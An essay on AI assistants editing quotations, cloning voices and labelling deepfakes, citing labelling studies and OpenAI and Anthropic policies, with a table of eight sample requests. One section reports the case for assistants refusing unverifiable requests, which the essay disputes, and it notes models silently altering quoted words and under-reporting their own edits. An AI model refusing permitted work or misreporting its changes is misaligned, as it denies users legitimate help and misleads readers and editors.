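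This suggests that the broadcaster's "AI-manipulated audio" caption may not be enough, because listeners might accept that somebody had altered the recording and still believe that the director had lost confidence in the grant. A confession is unusually damaging, though, and a milder invented remark might leave a weaker impression. Playing the original sentence beside the altered one would also give listeners something to replace the false impression with, which a warning alone doesn't.

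General warnings about deepfakes can also make people doubt genuine videos. Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, told people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6 percent picked out the deepfake as the only fake, and the rest chose at least one genuine video. Someone picking one video at random would have been right 20 percent of the time. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in two experiments that warnings did not help people spot manipulated political videos, but did make them more likely to call genuine ones fake.

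Labelling a single item avoids some of that general suspicion, but it can discredit true material. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a headline whether it was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". It arose largely because people assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely by itself. The student's teacher might assume the same about her essay.

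Meta had this problem with photographs in 2024. It labelled files "Made with AI" when their metadata indicated the use of AI, and photographers complained that the label appeared on real pictures they had only retouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July, acknowledging that minor edits had triggered the old label.

These results support an exemption for noise removal and similar repairs. If a radio station had to announce "edited with AI" every time it filtered out a hum, some listeners would doubt that the director had said the clinic might close, and she would find it harder to convince them. One drawback of the exemption is that listeners who grow used to labels may take an unlabelled clip as genuine when its maker has ignored the law.

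## What AI assistants are told to refuse

Companies that build AI assistants can act before an edit is made, whereas a label reaches the audience only afterwards. They can train a model to decline a request, question it or carry it out differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave, and its *Usage policies* (2026) list what customers may not do with them. Both deal more clearly with outright forgery than with a request to change one word of a real quotation.

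### What OpenAI forbids

OpenAI's usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, ban defamation, impersonation, deceit and political campaigning. They also ban using someone's voice or photorealistic image without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The Republican film of James Talarico reading his posts would break several of these rules if a campaign made it with OpenAI's tools today. Customers who break them can lose access.

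Whether an edit is deceitful depends partly on what the user knows. A reporter who has ChatGPT change "may" to "will" in a clinic director's quotation, then prints the result as her words, is deceiving his readers. If he asks ChatGPT to polish a draft and overlooks the same change, he is only careless, though his readers see the same false quotation. OpenAI doesn't try to settle such cases, and warns that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations".

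The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, but OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that most of the document consists of guidelines that users and developers can override. Honesty is one of these guidelines. By default, a model shouldn't mislead the user, the developer or third parties, who would include a newspaper's readers. An explicit instruction can override this default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company names its chatbot Fred and doesn't want customers to know that it runs on GPT-4. If a customer asks, the model is supposed to deflect the question. OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead others may still break its usage policies.

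A model that follows the Model Spec can therefore write text the customer isn't allowed to use. OpenAI accepts this because many kinds of misuse depend on what somebody does with the text afterwards, which a model can't detect. The company deals with this misuse mainly through other controls, such as monitoring.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a long section on when a model should refuse. It covers weapons, private data, hateful content and much else, but not altered quotations. The nearest example is a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should refuse, then offer to explain how to appeal an insurer's decision. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since then. The changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, false premises and a model's own limits, and none addresses editing other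 people's words.

For everyday editing, the most useful rule is "Avoid overstepping". When a user asks a model to transform a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, the model should change only what the user asked it to change. In OpenAI's example, a developer gives the model a short program that contains a bug, asks it to add labels showing what type of data each part handles, and wants only the modified code back. The model should add the labels and leave the bug in place. If a user makes the same request in a chat, the model should still leave the bug but also point it out.

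Many of the changes in the student-essay experiments would break this rule, since nobody who asks for a grammar check wants the argument reversed. But the rule doesn't protect the clinic director from a user who explicitly asks for "will", because then the false word is what the user requested.

Anthropic takes a broader approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. The document doesn't fully cover some models built for specialised uses, so its rules don't necessarily apply to every Anthropic model. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or speaking as another character. A press quotation that Claude drafts for an executive seems closer to these than to a claim of Claude's own. If so, whether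 Claude may write a misleading quotation for somebody else to publish would depend on the harm the quotation could do rather than on a rule that Claude must not lie.

### Checking that the speaker agreed

OpenAI's rule on likenesses forbids a use only if the person has not consented and the result could confuse people. It therefore allows some uses that the person never approved, which might include a sketch with an obviously synthetic voice. OpenAI's earlier *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) was stricter, telling users not to edit an image or video of any real individual without explicit consent. Read literally, that would forbid correcting red eyes in a wedding photograph until every guest pictured had agreed.

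The Model Spec largely avoids the problem in speech by restricting models to preset voices. The assistant can slow down or sound more cheerful, but it shouldn't imitate the clinic director's voice.

A service that clones voices needs a way to check whose voice it is copying. It could ask the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud and compare the reading with the sample she supplied. This would stop a stranger who had only an old recording of her, unless he cloned her voice with another tool and played the clone into the microphone. YouTube also checks identity, but to help people find copies of themselves in other people's videos. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* reports that people who want this service must submit a government ID and a short video selfie.

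Such checks can confirm who someone is, but not which words she agreed to. Suppose the director lets a radio station clone her voice in January to announce the clinic's opening hours. In March, a producer types in her sentence about closing the clinic. The identity check still passes and the station still has her consent form, but she never agreed to this use. The American screen actors' contract is better designed because it requires a reasonably specific description of the alteration. A cloning service could go further and send the director each finished clip for approval, although approving each one would be tedious for someone who had agreed to narrate an audiobook.

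Provenance records don't solve this problem either. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that OpenAI said in March 2026 that every video made with its Sora generator carried visible and invisible provenance signals and C2PA metadata. These records could show that the clip of the director came from Sora, but not that she had agreed to it.

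### Testing whether models follow the rules

A developer's published rules describe how it intends its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated way to check. Software splits the developer's published specification into separate statements about behaviour, generates prompts to test each one, and uses models to judge whether the answers comply. At a minimum, a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own rules when judged by another of its models.

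For "Avoid overstepping", such a test might ask a model to correct the spelling in a paragraph that quotes the director, then check whether the quotation still contains "may". Using a model for that check would be risky, because the checking models described earlier often approved a changed claim when the text around it had also changed. Ordinary software could compare the quotation before and after the edit far more reliably.

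A test built from a specification can't show much about a subject the specification leaves out. If a user asks a model to put "will" into another person's statement, and the rules don't cover altering someone else's words, the tester has no agreed answer to score the model against. The model could comply, warn the user or refuse, and each response would be consistent with some reading of OpenAI's general rules on honesty and helpfulness.

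### Eight requests

The table applies the four tests to requests that an assistant might plausibly receive.

| Request | Exact wording | Meaning | Consent | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove fillers from my own podcast | Fails slightly | Passes, if the pauses don't matter | Passes for the host; guests may differ | Rarely needed |
| Fix the grammar inside a source's quotation | Fails | Passes, if only the grammar changes | Usually absent | Readers see no sign of the change |
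| Strengthen an executive's draft quotation that she will approve | No spoken original to match | Passes, if the final version is what she means | Passes once she approves | Needed if readers would think she said it aloud |
| Cut the second half of an opponent's sentence | Passes for the words that remain | Fails, if the cut part limits the rest | Absent | An ellipsis shows only that something is missing |
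| Dub an interviewee in her own voice | Does not apply | Depends on the translation | Needed for the voice | Needed |
| Film a rival reading his real posts | Passes | The words survive; the delivery is invented | Absent | Needed throughout |
| Change "may" to "will" in a witness statement | Fails | Fails | Only the witness could make the change | Needs a visible, dated correction |
| Write an obvious parody | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not needed | The joke itself provides it |

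The responses suggested below are inferences from newsroom and court practice. OpenAI requires them only where the text attributes a rule to the company.

An assistant should remove the fillers from the podcast. Only the exact wording test counts against the edit, and people don't listen to a podcast for the host's "ums". The software does need to distinguish a filler from the same word used properly, because deleting "like" is harmless in "I, like, support the plan" but turns "I like the plan" into nonsense. If a guest pauses before answering a difficult question, the assistant should leave the pause in or point it out to the host.

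Whether to correct the grammar in a quotation depends on the publication. The Associated Press forbids it, while the Canadian Press allows some corrections. An assistant asked to make the correction can do so, point out that the words are inside quotation marks, and offer a paraphrase as an alternative. More often, a reporter will ask for help with the grammar of a whole article that contains quotations. That request doesn't clearly cover other people's words, so an assistant should leave the quotations alone. It should also list any that seem to contain typing errors, since the reporter may have misheard or mistyped something the source said correctly.

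Strengthening the executive's quotation is ordinary press-office work. She made no earlier remark that the change could misreport, and she can reject the new version. If she approves "We are proud of this result" in place of "We are quite pleased", the statement becomes hers, just as a speech written by someone else becomes a politician's when he delivers it. But her approval can't make a factual claim true. If the draft says a battery "may last ten years", an assistant should ask for evidence before changing "may" to "will". It should also write "said in a statement" unless she spoke the words, and mark the text as a draft for her approval.

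Exact wording and meaning conflict most sharply when someone cuts an opponent's sentence. If Talarico's remark ends at the welcome mat, every remaining word is real, but the lock on the door is missing. Refusing all such requests would be a poor rule, because many sentences have an unimportant second half. If an opponent says, "I'll vote against the bill, and I hope to see you all at the barbecue," an editor can cut the part about the barbecue without losing anything important. An assistant therefore has to read the part the user wants to remove. It could offer a shorter version of Talarico's remark that keeps both the welcome mat and the lock, and decline to prepare one that leaves out the lock. OpenAI's campaigning ban is a separate obstacle, because it would also apply to a campaign that wanted the honest version.

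An assistant asked to dub the interviewee can usually help, but only with part of the job. It can translate her words and flag doubtful lines, such as an idiom with two possible meanings. A model limited to preset voices can't reproduce her voice, and a tool that can should do so only with her permission. The producer still needs someone who knows both languages to check the result, and should tell viewers about the dub.

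OpenAI's policies rule out an AI-generated video of a political rival reading his own posts, even if it reproduces every word exactly, because he did not consent and viewers would probably think he recorded it. A prominent notice that he never recorded the video might remove the confusion, but the ban on campaigning would still apply if a campaign made it. An assistant can instead prepare dated captions of the posts, which a journalist could also use.

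In most cases, an assistant should firmly refuse to change what a witness statement says. Suppose a witness to a robbery wrote, "I may recognise the driver if I see him again," and a lawyer asks an assistant to change it to "I will recognise the driver." The edit would make her sound more certain than she was, and a jury might convict somebody as a result. OpenAI tells its models not to facilitate illicit behaviour, but a user who pastes in one sentence and asks for "more confident wording" may not reveal that it is evidence. Once it is clear that the sentence is evidence, the assistant should leave it unchanged and offer to draft a neutral question asking the witness how sure she is. If the witness wants to correct her statement, the assistant can help her write a dated addition that leaves the original readable.

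AI assistants should readily help with parody. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user writing a satirical article asks for invented government statistics, and the model supplies them. The stated reason is that this isn't a lie if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. That reason is incomplete for published work, because readers also have to get the joke. "We may have to close the clinic if the ducks withdraw their funding" is obviously a joke and needs no label, but an invented quotation that makes the director sound a little harsher than usual would need one, and probably wouldn't be funny. Asking for her consent would defeat the purpose of parody, since few people approve a good joke at their own expense.

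### The argument over refusal

People who favour refusal point out that an assistant usually can't verify what it is told, such as whether an executive will see the draft, whether an interviewee signed a form, or whether a "parody" will reach voters without its title. The person being quoted isn't in the conversation to object, and suing over a quotation can take years, as it did for Jeffrey Masson. They conclude that an assistant should decline when it can't tell whether a request is honest and the possible harm is serious.

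The argument against refusing is that most people who ask for help with a quotation have a good reason. Suppose 1,000 press officers ask an assistant to strengthen a draft quotation, and 20 of them don't intend to show it to the speaker. Refusing everyone inconveniences 980 honest people and barely slows down the other 20, who can type the stronger word themselves. Word processors let users replace "may" with "will", and few people blame their makers for a forged quotation.

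OpenAI mostly takes this side for text. Its Model Spec tells models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and not to act as enforcers of law or morality. It also allows a model to translate or tidy some restricted material that a user has supplied, on the grounds that the user already has the material and many simpler tools could make the same change, so the model's help adds little danger.

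That argument is persuasive for a one-word change in a written quotation, but it supports more caution with voices and faces. A dishonest producer can type "not" into a written quotation himself, but he needs a tool that can imitate the director to add the word convincingly to her recording. A refusal by that tool hinders him, even if he can find another. Companies that offer cloned speech should therefore ask for more proof of consent than companies that offer text editing.

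The argument that responsibility lies with the publisher is sound but incomplete. A newspaper chooses what to print and has an editor who can check it. OpenAI's *Service terms* also make people who build and share customised versions of ChatGPT solely responsible, as between themselves and the company, for the output based on their instructions. If a newsroom built one with the instruction "make every quotation punchier", it would have little excuse for the results.

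But a publisher can't take meaningful responsibility for a change it doesn't know about. Benj Edwards thought his notes contained Scott Shambaugh's words, so he didn't choose to misquote anyone when he published them. Even if publishers bear the responsibility, an assistant should tell the user when it has changed someone else's words.

Refusal also works badly against accidental changes, which may well be more common than deliberate ones. A request for a grammar check gives the assistant no reason to refuse. The assistant can prevent the harm only by leaving the quotations intact.

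### Options short of refusal

An assistant can often meet a legitimate need without producing a misleading quotation. The four options below are again inferences from newsroom and court practice, and each has weaknesses.

If a reporter finds the director's sentence clumsy, an assistant could paraphrase it without quotation marks: The director told residents that the clinic might have to close if the grant failed. Readers then know that the wording may not be hers. This is the best general answer to a request for smoother wording, but it doesn't excuse changing her meaning. "The director said the clinic would close" is just as false without quotation marks, and slightly harder to catch, because no one can check it by searching for the exact words.

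Ellipses and brackets are suitable for cutting a digression from a long quotation, but they are a poor way to handle edits that change the meaning. In "We [will] have to close the clinic", the brackets show that somebody altered a word, but most readers will assume the editor was clarifying the sentence, not making it stronger. An assistant should use brackets to explain something the speaker left unclear, such as which clinic she meant, and never to replace a hedge.

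An assistant could return the edited article with a list of changes, such as "In the director's quotation, 'fail' became 'fails'; no other quoted words changed." The reporter can then reverse the correction in a few seconds. Ordinary comparison software should produce the list, because a model that describes its own edits may leave one out. The list protects well against accidental changes, but it offers almost no protection against dishonesty, because only the reporter sees it and someone who wanted to mislead readers would find it useful.

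An assistant asked to edit a quotation could ask whether the speaker has approved the wording, as a careful colleague would. The question might remind an honest press officer to get the speaker's approval, but a dishonest one will say yes. Asking this to decide whether to help also conflicts with OpenAI's Model Spec, which says a model should never ask about intent in order to choose between helping and refusing. In the Spec's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, and OpenAI marks it as a mistake for the model to ask whether he plans to build one.

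OpenAI has a point, since such a question insults honest users and stops few dishonest ones. But the Model Spec does allow questions that help a model do the job properly. "Is this from a recording, or is it a draft for her to approve?" is one of these, because an assistant should preserve the words of a recorded remark but can freely rewrite a draft. If the user doesn't answer, the assistant can treat the words as a real quotation, since a mistake in that direction is safer. An overly cautious edit of a draft wastes a minute of a press officer's time, but a speaker may never find out that her recorded words were changed.

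These safeguards are easier to apply in a chat than in an automated system. Suppose a news agency has a model translate thousands of articles a day and instructs it to return only the translation. Under the Model Spec, the model should follow the instruction without comment, since a warning in the output might end up in the published article. Nobody would see a list of changes or answer a question about approval. The agency would have to build those checks itself, for example by having its software hold any article in which a quotation has lost an "if" or a "may" until an editor has checked it.
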